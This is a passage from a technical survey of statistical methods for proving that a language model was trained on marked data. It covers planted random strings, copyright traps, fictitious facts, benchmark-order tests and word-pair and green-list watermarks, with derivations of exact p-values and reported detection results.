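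For some unmarked text, the owner can know the null distribution exactly. Web documents often contain long random strings, such as the cryptographic hashes used to identify files. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) uses these strings in place of a held-out set. For each real identifier, the tester generates 127 others with the same structure and ranks all 128 by how strongly the suspect model responds to them. If the model never trained on the real identifier, that identifier is equally likely to have any rank. One identifier can't give a p-value below 1/128, so the test checks whether the ranks of many identifiers together depart from a uniform distribution.

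Even if nobody planted a mark, a document may contain a string, such as a hash, that could have turned out differently, so the model is not the only source of randomness. The test works only for documents that contain such strings, and if a hash appears on a thousand websites, the model may have been trained on a copy from any of them.

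## Exact tests that compare the published mark with marks that could have been drawn

Instead of relying on hashes that happen to be in its articles, the publisher can draw a random string and plant it in an article before publication. It can later measure how well a suspect model predicts that string compared with the others that could have been drawn. If the planted string ranks near the top, either the model has information about the draw or the publisher happened to draw a string that the model would predict well anyway. The probability of that coincidence is easy to calculate.

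### The rank lemma

Let $\mathcal X$ be a set of $N$ possible marks, and let $X$ be the mark that the publisher drew. If a model $f$ has loss $\ell(f,x)$ on mark $x$, the rank of $x$ is the number of marks, including $x$ itself, that the model predicts at least as well:

$$\operatorname{rank}(f,x)=\#\{x'\in\mathcal X:\ \ell(f,x')\le\ell(f,x)\}.$$

Zhang and colleagues base their training data proof on the following lemma. If $X$ is uniform on $\mathcal X$ and independent of $f$, then for every $k$

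$$\Pr[\operatorname{rank}(f,X)\le k]\le\frac kN .$$

To prove this, we fix the model and consider the marks whose rank is at most $k$. The model predicts all of them at least as well as the one with the highest loss, so they all count towards that mark's rank. That rank is at most $k$, so there are at most $k$ such marks. Since $X$ is equally likely to be any of the $N$ marks, it is one of these with probability at most $k/N$. This bound is the same for every model, so it also holds after averaging over the random choices made in training.

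The definition has to count ties against the publisher. If the publisher counted only marks with a strictly lower loss, every string would rank first under a model that gave them all the same loss, and the publisher would accuse that model whichever mark was drawn.

The publisher's nine-digit number is one of a billion possibilities. If 42 of them, including the real one, have a loss at least as low as the real one's, the p-value is $42/10^9$. For a false-positive rate of one in a million, the publisher can claim that the model was trained on its data if its number has one of the 1,000 lowest losses.

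This also solves the problem from the previous section of a model whose loss on one record is 0 or 1 with equal probability even if it wasn't trained on that record. Suppose that record is one of the billion numbers and the loss on all the others is 1. If the publisher drew that number, it would falsely accuse the company half the time, but the chance of drawing it is one in a billion, so the overall false-positive rate is one in two billion.

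Ranking a billion numbers takes a lot of computing, so a publisher may prefer to compare its number with a random sample of $m$ others. If $B$ of them have a loss at least as low as the real number's, the p-value is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+B}{m+1}.$$

For an innocent model, the real number is one more random draw, so it is equally likely to have any rank among the $m+1$ numbers. With 999 alternatives, the smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/1,000, even if the real number would rank first among all billion. Reporting $B/m$ instead would give a p-value of zero for one innocent model in a thousand. To reach a p-value of one in a million, the publisher would have to sample at least 999,999 alternatives.

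### Breaking the conditions

Many publishing systems build article numbers from the date. Suppose an article from 5 November 2026 has the number 202611057. A language model that has learned how people write dates will predict this number better than most random ones, so the number could rank near the top even for a model that wasn't trained on the article. The draw wasn't uniform over the billion nine-digit numbers. If only the last digit was random, the publisher has ten possible numbers to compare, and its p-value can't be below 0.1. If the draw was uneven but the publisher knows the probabilities, it can calculate the p-value by adding up the probabilities of all the marks that score at least as well as the real one.

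A uniform draw is not enough if other people repeat the number, as they did with the name Harry Potter. If the article contains a serious error, other newspapers may quote its number when they report the correction, and a company that excludes the publisher's whole website could still train on those reports. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding a random string in the page's code, where readers don't see it and have no reason to repeat it.

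The publisher can also invalidate the test by choosing which result to report after seeing them all. Suppose it measures the loss after each of twenty different prompts and reports only the prompt that gives its number the best rank. If the twenty ranks were independent, the number would land in the top 1% at least once about 18% of the time, even if the model had not been trained on the marked data. The publisher should choose one prompt before it looks at the results for the real number. Alternatively, it can score every candidate number by its lowest loss over the twenty prompts and then rank those scores, which gives every candidate the same advantage.

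### Random strings and look-alike letters

Wei and colleagues tried two kinds of mark. One is the repeated random string described earlier, scored by the model's loss on it. They report the result as a z-score, the number of standard deviations between the real string's loss and the average loss of randomly sampled strings. If the null distribution is normal, a z-score of −4 corresponds to a false-positive rate of about three in 100,000. The distribution looked roughly normal in their plots, but such plots are poor evidence about the far tail. A tester who wants an exact guarantee has to count how many sampled strings have a loss at least as low as the real string's.

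Most of the design experiments used small models trained on 100 million tokens. The gains from marking more documents fade after about 200, partly because a loss can't go below zero. Making the string longer continues to help because the loss is averaged over more characters, so it varies less among strings the model has never seen. In a separate experiment, strings made of rare tokens were easier to detect than strings of common characters.

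The other mark replaces ordinary letters with characters from other alphabets that look the same on screen. Wei and colleagues use 28 such substitutions. The simpler version decides at random whether to make each substitution throughout the whole collection, which gives $2^{28}$, or about 268 million, possible marks. The stronger version makes these choices separately for each word in the vocabulary. A marked "dream" looks the same to the reader but may reach the model as four tokens instead of one. With 256 documents, this mark was about as easy to detect as a random string of 20 characters.

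Look-alike letters work less well when many owners use them. A short word has only a few possible spellings, so most of them will appear in the training data, and the model will learn the alternatives along with the real mark. This reduces the test's power but doesn't cause false positives as long as the owners draw their marks independently. Random strings hardly interfere with one another because so many are possible.

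Wei and colleagues tested whether a large model would memorise such strings by looking for cryptographic hashes in BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter open model trained mainly on one pass through 341 billion tokens. They chose frequent hashes from a collection of question-and-answer websites and compared BLOOM's loss on each with its loss on random strings of the same format. Hashes that occurred more than about 90 times were reliably detectable at a z-score of −2. Some 128-character hashes reached −10 with as few as 12 occurrences, while 32-character hashes needed more than 100 for a strong result. Two long hashes that occurred often gave weak results because most of the repetitions were in a single document.

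This is the best evidence here that planted strings can work at the scale of a large pretraining run, but the threshold of −2 is lenient. It allows a false-positive rate of about 2% if the null distribution is normal. The smaller, 7-billion-parameter BLOOM model memorised only the most frequent hashes.

### Copyright traps

Mapmakers used to add streets that didn't exist to catch people who copied their maps. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar idea to books. The researchers worked with the developers of CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on 3 trillion tokens, and inserted a different trap into each of 7,500 public-domain books. Another language model generated most of the traps, which were 25, 50 or 100 tokens long. Each of these appeared between 1 and 1,000 times in its book, and the training run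 passed over the books twice.

The best score compared the model's loss on a trap with the loss of a reference model not trained on it. For 100-token traps repeated 1,000 times, the AUC was 0.748. It fell to 0.639 with 100 repetitions, and to 0.557 for 25-token traps repeated 1,000 times. Without traps, existing methods did little better than guessing. The AUC was still rising when training ended, and it was higher for traps to which the reference model assigned low probability.

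An AUC of 0.748 means that a randomly chosen unused trap scores better than the real one about a quarter of the time. A rank test on one trap would therefore give an average p-value of about 0.25, which is weak evidence about a single book. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, an owner could combine about 35 such books to get 80% power at a false-positive rate of one in a million. But repeating a 100-token trap 1,000 times adds 100,000 tokens to a book, about the length of the average book in the experiment. Meeus and colleagues see the method as more practical for online publishers, who can spread hidden copies across many pages. They confirmed that a common web crawler collects text from an invisible part of a page.

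Meeus and colleagues drew their copyright traps at random and generated the unused ones in the same way with a different random seed, which counters Wei and colleagues' argument that copyright traps lack the randomness needed for a hypothesis test. Meeus and colleagues didn't calculate a false-positive rate for accusing a model over a particular book, but an owner could calculate one by generating 999 unused traps and applying the rank lemma.

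### Made-up facts

A model can also memorise a fact that the owner words differently each time. In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui and colleagues invented a dessert called Heritage Pie. They drew its country, meat, vegetable and fruit at random from lists of plausible answers, and got Argentina, pheasant, okra and papaya. A language model then wrote many different documents about it. The test compares the suspect model's loss on the published combination with its loss on 1,000 random combinations from the same lists.

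For a model with 160 million parameters and 100 million training tokens, 256 documents were enough for a z-score of −1.7, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.05. Cui and colleagues then continued training OLMo-7B, which had already seen 2.5 trillion tokens, on another 100 million tokens and 1,000 documents about the pie. The z-score was −5.4, and it was still −4.6 after further training on trivia questions. Under a normal distribution, −5.4 corresponds to a p-value of about four in 100 million, but an exact p-value from 1,000 comparisons can't be lower than about 0.001.

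This mark also works with text-only access. Cui and colleagues asked the trained model about each ingredient 100 times, and on average 76.5% of the answers were right. They compared this with the accuracy they would have measured had other combinations been correct, and obtained a z-score of 15.8. Under a normal distribution, that would mean a p-value of about $2\times10^{-56}$. But with 50 options on each of four lists, there are only 6.25 million possible pies, so no exact p-value can be below $1.6\times10^{-7}$, which would still be strong evidence.

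| Mark | Model and training data | Repetitions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | Small models, 100 million tokens | About 200 documents | Little gain from adding more |
| Hash found in training data | 176 billion parameters, 341 billion tokens | About 90 occurrences | z-score below −2 |
| Trap of 100 tokens | 1.3 billion parameters, 3 trillion tokens | 1,000 in one book, seen twice | AUC of 0.748 |
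| Made-up fact | 160 million parameters, 100 million tokens | 256 documents | z-score below −1.7 |

These numbers are for detection at lenient thresholds. An owner who wants a false-positive rate of one in a million will probably need more repetitions, longer marks or several marks.

### What deduplication removes

Developers usually remove duplicates from training data, which weakens a mark that depends on repetition. If deduplication leaves one copy of a 100-token trap, Meeus and colleagues' results suggest an AUC of about 0.55, where random guessing gives 0.5. Deduplication doesn't raise a rank test's false positive rate, but it can remove the signal the test is meant to detect.

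Whether deduplication removes a mark depends on the filter. Cui and colleagues planted marks in 10 million tokens of web text and tried two standard deduplication filters. The first, which removes long identical passages, caught about half of the copies of a repeated 100-token text. It missed random 10-character strings, which were too short, and documents about a made-up pie, which shared no long passages. The second, which removes whole documents that are more than 80% similar, missed all three marks. Meeus and colleagues say that most developers deduplicate whole documents, because searching terabytes of text for repeated passages takes a lot of computation.

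The good result for random strings may not apply to the strings owners would want to use, because a string long enough to give strong evidence is also easier to remove. Wei and colleagues used 80-character strings in their experiments with larger models, and the filter on identical passages may catch strings of that length.

One way around this is to vary the copies. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) studies traps in which a few tokens differ from copy to copy. In a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters, changing four tokens per copy reduced the AUC only from 0.90 to 0.87. The paper acknowledges that a developer who deliberately looks for the traps could still remove them. Cui and colleagues plotted how often each phrase occurred against how well another model predicted it. Random strings and repeated passages stood out from ordinary text, but made-up facts did not.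 However, people are more likely to copy a plausible made-up fact, such as a story about a pie, than a hidden random string, so the fact has to stay hidden from readers to remain independent evidence.

### Publishing one of two copies

In *A General Framework for Data-Use Auditing of ML Models*, Huang, Gong and Reiter (2024) replace one large random choice with many small ones. The owner makes two slightly altered copies of each record and tosses a coin to decide which one to publish. The auditor later applies any membership inference score to both copies. If the developer didn't train on the published copies, each has a 50% chance of scoring higher than its unpublished partner.

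The calculation is then the same as for Anna's coin tosses, and a small advantage can be detected when there are many records. If training makes the published copy win 55% of the time, about 3,100 pairs give 80% power at a false-positive rate of one in a million.

The test is sequential, so the auditor can examine records one at a time and stop when the evidence is strong enough. Checking repeatedly against an ordinary threshold would raise the false-positive rate, because the count could exceed the threshold by chance at any check. Huang, Gong and Reiter therefore designed the test so that the owner can set its false-positive rate in advance. They applied it to image classifiers and large general-purpose models.

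The main difficulty is again power. *Anonymity Unveiled* (2024), which proposes a competing method, points out that this approach assumes the owner can mark between 1% and 10% of the training data. The paper tested the approach with less marked data and concluded that auditing in that setting remains a major challenge.

### The order of a benchmark

The creators of a language model benchmark usually publish its test questions in one particular order, and a model trained on the file may learn that order. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, compare the probability that a model assigns to the published order with the probabilities it assigns to random shuffles. If every order was equally likely to be published, the rank lemma applies, with the order as the mark.

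Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens, including copies of ten test sets. With 100 shuffles, the p-value can't be below 1/101, and every test set that occurred at least ten times reached this limit. To get smaller p-values without billions of shuffles, they divided each test set into 50 groups of neighbouring questions. For each group, they measured how much the published order's log-probability exceeded the average for shuffled versions, then applied a t-test to the 50 differences. One test set with ten copies gave a p-value of about $2\times10^{-11}$. This method detected some sets with two copies and was fairly reliable at about four, but it failed at one.

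The t-test is approximate, and the approximation may be poor so far into the tail. For an exact test, the owner can compare each group with just one shuffled version. If the model wasn't trained on the benchmark and the benchmark was randomly ordered, the published order wins each comparison with probability at most one half. Winning all 50 comparisons would therefore give a p-value of at most $2^{-50}$, or about $9\times10^{-16}$.

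Both versions need the original order to be random, and nobody can be sure that it was for existing benchmarks. If the questions have serial numbers, or similar questions are next to each other, a capable model will assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one, even if it hasn't trained on the benchmark. The test flagged 14 of MMLU's 57 files for at least one of two models that hadn't trained on it. One was GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, and the other had trained only on biomedical literature. Oren and colleagues left these files out and combined the results for the rest, but they accept that the outcome is no longer proof.

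The study found little evidence that popular open models had trained on the other benchmarks. The exception was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral-7B on a set of science questions. The results table has 38 p-values, so if they were independent and no model had trained on the benchmarks, at least one would be this low about 4% of the time.

Creators of new benchmarks can avoid the problem by shuffling the questions before publication. This guarantees that every order was equally likely, which Oren and colleagues otherwise have to assume. The order is the mark, and the number of possible orders for a thousand questions has more than 2,500 digits, so it places no practical limit on how small the p-value can be. However, a developer can remove this mark by shuffling the questions again before training.

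### The word-pair watermark

The language-model tests described so far need the model's probabilities, except for Cui and colleagues' questions about the pie. *RepoMark* (2025), which marks computer code by renaming parts of it, also needs them and suggests that a court could order a company to provide them. Without such an order, a benchmark owner needs a test that works on generated text.

The word-pair watermark of Huang and colleagues (a different group from Huang, Gong and Reiter) changes how often certain words occur in the same question. The owner counts how many questions contain each word and keeps the words ranked 50th to 500th. These words form roughly 100,000 pairs, and the owner draws 250 pairs at random as the key.

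The owner then looks for questions that contain exactly one word of a key pair. A language model (GPT-5) adds the missing word or removes the one already there, if it can do so without changing the question's meaning or correct answer. Either edit makes the pair more correlated, since the words now appear together or not at all. The owner runs this process three times. For example, a question about which "activity" would protect the habitats of "animals" became one about which "action by people on the planet" would protect those of "wildlife".

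To test a suspect model, the auditor sends it the same short request for a question 20,000 times. For each pair of words $i$ and $j$, the auditor calculates the correlation $\hat C_{ij}$ between their appearances in the replies and subtracts the correlation $R_{ij}$ in the original, unmarked dataset:

$$\hat A_{ij}=\hat C_{ij}-R_{ij}.$$

A pair counts as a hit if $\hat A_{ij}$ is at least $\tau$, which Huang and colleagues set to 0.03. Suppose there are $N$ candidate pairs, of which $K$ are hits, and $d$ pairs in the key, of which $x$ are hits. The score is the share of hits among key pairs minus the share among all other pairs:

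$$s=\frac xd-\frac{K-x}{N-d}.$$

If the replies have no connection with the key, drawing the key is like drawing $d$ balls without replacement from an urn with $K$ red balls among $N$. The number of red balls has a hypergeometric distribution, so the p-value is

$$p=\sum_{j=x}^{\min(K,d)}\frac{\binom Kj\binom{N-K}{d-j}}{\binom Nd}.$$

Suppose there are 10,000 candidate pairs, of which 500 are hits and 250 are in the key. A model that wasn't trained on the marked data should produce 12.5 hits in the key on average. If the auditor finds 25, the score is $0.100-0.049=0.051$, and the formula gives a p-value of 0.00073. A normal approximation gives about 0.0002, which overstates the evidence by a factor of more than three. To keep the false-positive rate at or below 1%, the auditor would need at least 22 hits in the key to make an accusation, which gives an actual rate of 0.71%.

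### Why the word-pair test is exact

Huang and colleagues prove that, for any fixed collection of replies, the probability over the draw of the key that $p\le\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. They prove the same bound for random replies, provided that the replies are independent of the key.

The proof holds the replies fixed, which also fixes every $\hat A_{ij}$ and therefore $K$, so only the key is random. Because the owner draws the key uniformly, the number of hits in it has exactly the hypergeometric distribution in the formula. The score increases with this number, so ranking keys by score is the same as ranking them by hits. Let $x^*$ be the smallest number of hits whose p-value is at most $\alpha$. An accusation requires at least $x^*$ hits in the key, and the probability of that is the p-value at $x^*$, which is at most $\alpha$. Averaging over the possible replies gives the second part.

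The theorem holds even if the replies are repetitive or the pairs share words, because neither affects how the owner drew the key. It also holds regardless of how the developer built the model. The auditor may choose $\tau$ after seeing the replies, as long as the choice doesn't use the key. Huang and colleagues chose $\tau$ with a separate set of keys.

In tests on two unmarked models with 1,000 random keys each, the false-positive rate generally stayed at or below the stated one. In the same paper, STAMP, a rival method that compares published and unpublished rephrasings, exceeded its stated rate.

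One unlucky key could cause false accusations against several models at once, for example if chatbots all tend to use many of its word pairs together.

### Detection rates and dilution

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned four models on marked versions of three benchmarks, with 1,000 questions from each and three passes over the data. They used five keys for each pair of model and benchmark, for a total of 60 runs. The two text-only baselines were TRACE and a version of Sander and colleagues' radioactivity test, both of which score generated tokens against a text watermark. The table shows how many of each model's 15 runs gave a p-value below 0.05.

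| Model | Word pairs | TRACE | Radioactivity test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 13 | 9 | 1 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 15 | 7 | 4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| All 60 runs | 58 | 36 | 10 |

Models not trained on the marked data would produce about three detections in 60 runs at this level. The word-pair method clearly did best, but its detector was not the only difference. It used GPT-5 to edit the questions, while the rivals used a much smaller model because their watermarks require control over how the editing model chooses each token. Being able to use a model like GPT-5 is a real advantage for an owner choosing a method today. On Gemma-2-9B, word pairs gave lower median p-values than even the radioactivity test with probability access, but on LLaMA-3-8B that radioactivity test was far stronger.

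The edits slightly damage the benchmark. Another language model classified them as preserving the correct answer in about 96% of questions. Average accuracy on the marked benchmarks differed from the original by around half a percentage point, whereas marking with look-alike letters changed it by more than five points.

Huang and colleagues also mixed the marked questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science problems, with 10,000 to 50,000 research paper abstracts. This table gives the median p-value over five keys.

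| Model | No other text | Marked share 3.3% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 0.0078 | 0.044 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.0016 | 0.0005 | 0.0009 | 0.014 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.00004 | 0.009 | 0.021 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00000003 | 0.0004 | 0.024 | 0.048 |

The two larger models still gave median p-values below 0.05 when marked text made up only 0.7% of the tokens, but the smaller ones didn't. None of the diluted results has a p-value near one in a million. More queries would help somewhat by making the correlations more precise, but they can't reveal a pattern the model hasn't learned.

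Huang and colleagues did not test the method on pretraining, which they say would have required too much computing. Even their smallest share, 0.7%, would be about 2.4 billion tokens in a training set the size of BLOOM's, or three million news articles of 800 tokens each.

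## Tests that score a model's predictions against a watermark key

A data owner can use a watermark key to make a slight change to every image or at almost every word, then check whether a suspect model's behaviour leans in the direction the key favours. The test adds up weak evidence from many places, so the model doesn't have to memorise any single change, whereas it has to learn a planted string or word pair well. This approach came to language models from image watermarking, and its first version used the cone formula almost unchanged.

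### A hidden direction in photographs

In *Radioactive data* (2020), Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues marked photographs so that any image classifier trained on them would carry a trace. They gave each class of pictures its own mark, because a network learns to ignore patterns that don't help it classify pictures, including ordinary image watermarks.

The image classifiers they studied have two parts. The first turns an image $x$ into $d$ numbers $\phi(x)$, called features. The second has a weight vector $w_i$ for each class $i$ and chooses the class with the largest value of $w_i^{\top}\phi(x)$. The owner draws a random unit vector $u_i$ for each class and shifts the features of that class's images slightly in that direction. Since training pulls $w_i$ towards the features of class $i$, $w_i$ gains a small component along $u_i$.

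The owner publishes pixels, not features, so the shift has to be pushed back into the picture. Sablayrolles and colleagues searched for an altered image $\tilde x$ that minimises

$$-(\phi(\tilde x)-\phi(x))^{\top}u+\lambda_1\lVert\tilde x-x\rVert+\lambda_2\lVert\phi(\tilde x)-\phi(x)\rVert .$$

The first term rewards movement along $u$, and the other two penalise changes to the pixels and the features. The optimisation also averages over random crops, because developers usually crop images during training. The marked images differed from the originals by about two brightness levels on a scale from 0 to 255.

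To test a classifier, the owner measures the cosine $\tau$ of the angle between $u_i$ and $w_i$. An innocent classifier's weights are unrelated to $u_i$, so the formula for a single cone gives the p-value, with $d$ in place of $n$ and $\tau$ in place of $t$. The paper instead prints $I_{\tau^2}(\frac12,\frac{d-1}{2})$, the probability that the cosine lies between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. For the 512 features of ResNet-18, a common small network, a cosine of 0.2 has a p-value of about 2.5 in a million, while the printed formula gives 0.999995. The mistake is probably only in the printed formula, because that formula couldn't have produced the tiny p-values that the paper reports for marked data.

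The owner combines the p-values from the $m$ classes by Fisher's method. If the model was not trained on the marked data, $-2\sum\ln p_i$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $2m$ degrees of freedom, because the owner drew the directions independently.

A network trained from scratch learns different features from the marking network, so the owner can't compare the random directions with its weights directly. Sablayrolles and colleagues ran unmarked images through both networks, fitted a linear map between the two sets of features, and used it to express the suspect network's weights in the marking network's coordinates. A poor fit reduces the test's power but doesn't raise the false-positive rate, because the map doesn't depend on the random directions. This random-key test is therefore exact for any innocent classifier.

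They trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. With 1% of the photographs marked, the p-value was about $10^{-4}$, and accuracy hardly changed. When they used central crops instead of random ones, the p-value rose to 0.22. With random crops and the same share of marked photographs, it was about $10^{-7}$ for a larger network, ResNet-50, and 0.007 for another design, VGG-16.

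### Testing an image classifier without its weights

An owner who can't see the weights can compare the model's loss on marked images with its loss on the unmarked originals. This worked only when at least 20% of the training images were marked. With smaller shares, the model did better on the originals.

There is no formula for the p-value of this comparison, because how much altering an image changes a network's loss depends on the network. Among classifiers that were not trained on the marked data, some may be more sensitive to the alteration than others. The cosine, by contrast, has a known null distribution because the owner drew the direction uniformly from a sphere. The owner could still get an exact p-value for the loss comparison by marking the same images with 999 other random keys and ranking the real key's loss among them, but this would require preparing 1,000 versions of the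 images.

Sablayrolles and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the suspect model's output probabilities, then applied the cosine test to that network. With 2% of the original training data marked, the test gave a p-value of about 0.001.

### How a green list marks text

A sentence can often continue in several ways. The green-list watermark, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this freedom while a language model writes. At each position, the software combines the secret key with the preceding $k$ tokens, called the window, to seed a random number generator, which selects a fraction $\gamma$ of the vocabulary as the green list. The software then adds a constant $\delta$ to the green tokens' logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities.

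If the green tokens had a combined probability $g$ before this change, they now have

$$\frac{g\,e^{\delta}}{g\,e^{\delta}+1-g}.$$

With $\delta=3$, the watermark raises the green tokens' combined probability $g$ from 25% to 87%. If the model was almost certain of a token that isn't green, so that $g$ was only 1%, the watermark raises it to 17%. Most of the evidence of the watermark therefore appears where several words would fit.

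To check a passage, the detector reconstructs the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. If the passage has no connection with the key, each of its $N$ tokens is green with probability $\gamma$. Treating the tokens as independent, the p-value for $s$ green tokens is the binomial tail

$$\Pr[S\ge s]=\sum_{j=s}^{N}\binom Nj\gamma^j(1-\gamma)^{N-j}.$$

An owner can mark existing text by rewriting it with a watermarked model, the method studied in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025). This may suit exam questions better than journalism, where a small change in wording can introduce an error or a misquotation.

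### Counting green tokens in a model's predictions

Sander and colleagues applied the same count to a model. In their main experiment, the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat wrote 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens. The watermark used a green list of 25% of the vocabulary, $\delta=3$ and a window of two tokens. They fine-tuned an older model, Llama 1, on mixtures of marked and unmarked pairs and tested whether the fine-tuned model's predictions were green more than 25% of the time.

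Training on marked text can teach a model to prefer green tokens only after windows that occurred in that text, because the green lists for different windows are unrelated. Most of a model's output follows other windows, and counting green tokens there adds noise.

With text-only access, Sander and colleagues prompted the suspect model with instructions like those in the marked data, then scored only the tokens whose windows occurred in marked text. This left 600,000 of about 1.5 million generated tokens to score. At one setting, this filter lowered the p-value from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-12}$ for 75,000 scored tokens.

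With access to the model's probabilities, the test can run in "reading mode". The tester feeds the suspect model marked text instead of having it generate text, and at each position records the token the model considers most likely to come next given the true preceding words. The test then checks whether that token is on the green list for the window. The watermark could have influenced the marked text at every position. In both versions, the test counts each combination of window and token only once, which is essential for calibration.

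The results depended on both the access to the model and what marked text the owner had.

| Access to the model | Owner has the marked text used in training | Owner has only other text with the same mark |
|---|---|---|
| Probability access | Below $10^{-30}$ with 1% of the data marked | Below $10^{-5}$ with 5% marked |
| Text-only access | Below $10^{-10}$ with 1% marked | Below $10^{-5}$ with about 10% marked |

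A news publisher would have the text, but a company that suspects a competitor of training on its chatbot's answers may not know which answers the competitor collected. A rough guess can still help. With 5% of the training data marked and access to the model's probabilities, the average p-value was about $10^{-6}$ when the developer had trained on only a thousandth of the text the owner tested, and below $10^{-30}$ when the developer had trained on a tenth.

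Most of these results are averages of $\log_{10}p$ over ten runs, so when the average is $-5$, individual runs may have p-values far from $10^{-5}$. The ten runs for each setting tested the same trained model on different text, because training ten models per setting would have cost too much. The results are therefore little help in estimating how much the evidence would vary if the developer trained the model again.

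The smallest p-values are also lower than a random choice of key can justify. The key in these experiments was a number below $2^{64}$, so an exact random-key p-value can't be smaller than about $5\times10^{-20}$. Values such as $10^{-30}$ come from treating the hash function as if it gave every window an independent green list. The difference doesn't matter in practice for an accusation, since either value would be overwhelming evidence if the test is calibrated.

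### What strengthens and weakens the trace

The trace is stronger when the model fits its training data more closely. In tests on a model fine-tuned entirely on marked text, raising the learning rate tenfold improved the average result from about $10^{-32}$ to $10^{-58}$. Using Q-LoRA, a popular method that needs fewer resources because it trains only a small set of added weights on a compressed model, weakened it to $10^{-11}$.

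A developer may also train the model again on other data. After a first round in which 10% of the data was marked, Sander and colleagues fine-tuned the model a second time on conversations written by people. With access to the model's probabilities, the average p-value rose from $10^{-15}$ to $10^{-8}$, which would still be strong evidence. The p-value became ten million times larger and its exponent roughly halved, but they describe the significance level itself as divided by two.

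The length of the window mattered even more. The next table covers text-only access, with all the fine-tuning text marked and 30,000 tokens scored. The second scheme, by Scott Aaronson and Hendrik Kirchner, replaces the green list with a random number for every token.

| Window | Green list | Aaronson and Kirchner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | $10^{-43.7}$ | $10^{-47.2}$ |
| 2 tokens | $10^{-10.2}$ | $10^{-18.4}$ |
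| 4 tokens | $10^{-1.4}$ | $10^{-2.8}$ |

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000 possible one-token windows, about a billion two-token windows, and about $10^{18}$ four-token windows. A longer window recurs less often in training, so the model has fewer chances to learn which tokens the key favours after it. It is also less likely to appear when the owner runs the test. With four-token windows, the green-list test found almost nothing, even though the model had been fine-tuned only on marked text.

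This creates a conflict for the owner, because longer windows also protect against the bad keys that Dao and colleagues found.

### How many tokens the test needs

A simple calculation shows why these tests score so many tokens. Suppose that each scored token is green with probability $\gamma$ for an innocent model and $\gamma+\varepsilon$ for a trained one, and that the tokens are independent. In an innocent model, the number of green tokens among $n$ has mean $n\gamma$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{n\gamma(1-\gamma)}$. The test accuses when the count is $z_\alpha$ standard deviations above the mean, where $\alpha$ is the false-positive rate. Training raises the expected count by $n\varepsilon$. For the count to pass the threshold with probability $1-\beta$, this increase has to equal about $z_\alpha+z_\beta$ standard deviations, which gives

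$$n\approx\frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\,\gamma(1-\gamma)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The formula leaves out the slight change in standard deviation after training. For a false-positive rate of one in a million and a power of 0.9, the two quantiles are 4.75 and 1.28. If training raises the green share from a base rate of 25% to 25.5%, the test needs about 273,000 independent tokens.

| Green share after training | Tokens for a rate of $10^{-3}$ | Tokens for a rate of $10^{-6}$ |
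|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1,400 | 2,700 |
| 26% | 36,000 | 68,000 |
| 25.5% | 143,000 | 273,000 |
| 25.1% | 3.6 million | 6.8 million |

Halving the excess quadruples the number of tokens the test needs, while a much stricter false-positive rate only about doubles it. It therefore helps to ignore irrelevant windows. Suppose that a tenth of the model's output follows windows on which training raised the green share by five points, and that the rest is unaffected. The average excess over all the output is half a point, so a tester who counts every token needs 273,000 of them. A tester who counts only the affected tenth needs 2,700 scored tokens, which means generating about 27,000.

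A test that can detect a half-point increase in the share of green tokens will detect it whatever the cause. If 25.5% of the tokens from a model that was never trained on marked data happened to be green under the key in use, this test would wrongly flag the model nine times out of ten.

### Contaminated benchmarks

The experiments on Llama 1 concerned fine-tuning. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) tried the test on pretraining in *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*. They had a model rewrite the questions of three exam benchmarks with a watermark, using a green list of half the vocabulary and a strong bias of $\delta=4$. They then trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 10 billion tokens in 10,000 steps, replacing the usual web text with the marked benchmarks in some steps.

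The benchmark's owner has the marked questions, so it can use reading mode if the developer releases the model or agrees to run the test. This table gives the p-value and, in brackets, the percentage-point gain in accuracy when the questions appeared in a different template from the one used in training.

| Steps on the benchmarks | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | 5,000 MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|---|
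| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.001 (+4.3) | 0.06 (+3.1) | $2\times10^{-6}$ (+5.1) |
| 8 | $3\times10^{-6}$ (+9.5) | $3\times10^{-5}$ (+9.9) | Below $10^{-12}$ (+10.2) |
| 16 | Below $10^{-12}$ (+18.2) | Below $10^{-12}$ (+24.9) | Below $10^{-12}$ (+23.5) |

Four steps out of 10,000 are 0.04% of the training data, far below the shares in the fine-tuning experiments. But each of these steps consisted entirely of benchmark questions and covered all of them, so the contamination was more concentrated than scattered copies on the web would be. The test is also best suited to detecting contamination that raises benchmark scores, since the p-value fell as the scores rose. Smaller models needed more repetitions to gain six points, but their p-values at that gain were similar, around $10^{-5}$.

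Another group got a worse result with a weaker mark. *STAMP Your Content* (2025), which presented the *STAMP* method based on published and unpublished rephrasings, also tested the green-list approach with $\delta=2$ and four copies of each question in 2 billion tokens. The p-values were 0.61 for ARC-Challenge and 0.13 for MMLU, so the test detected neither benchmark.

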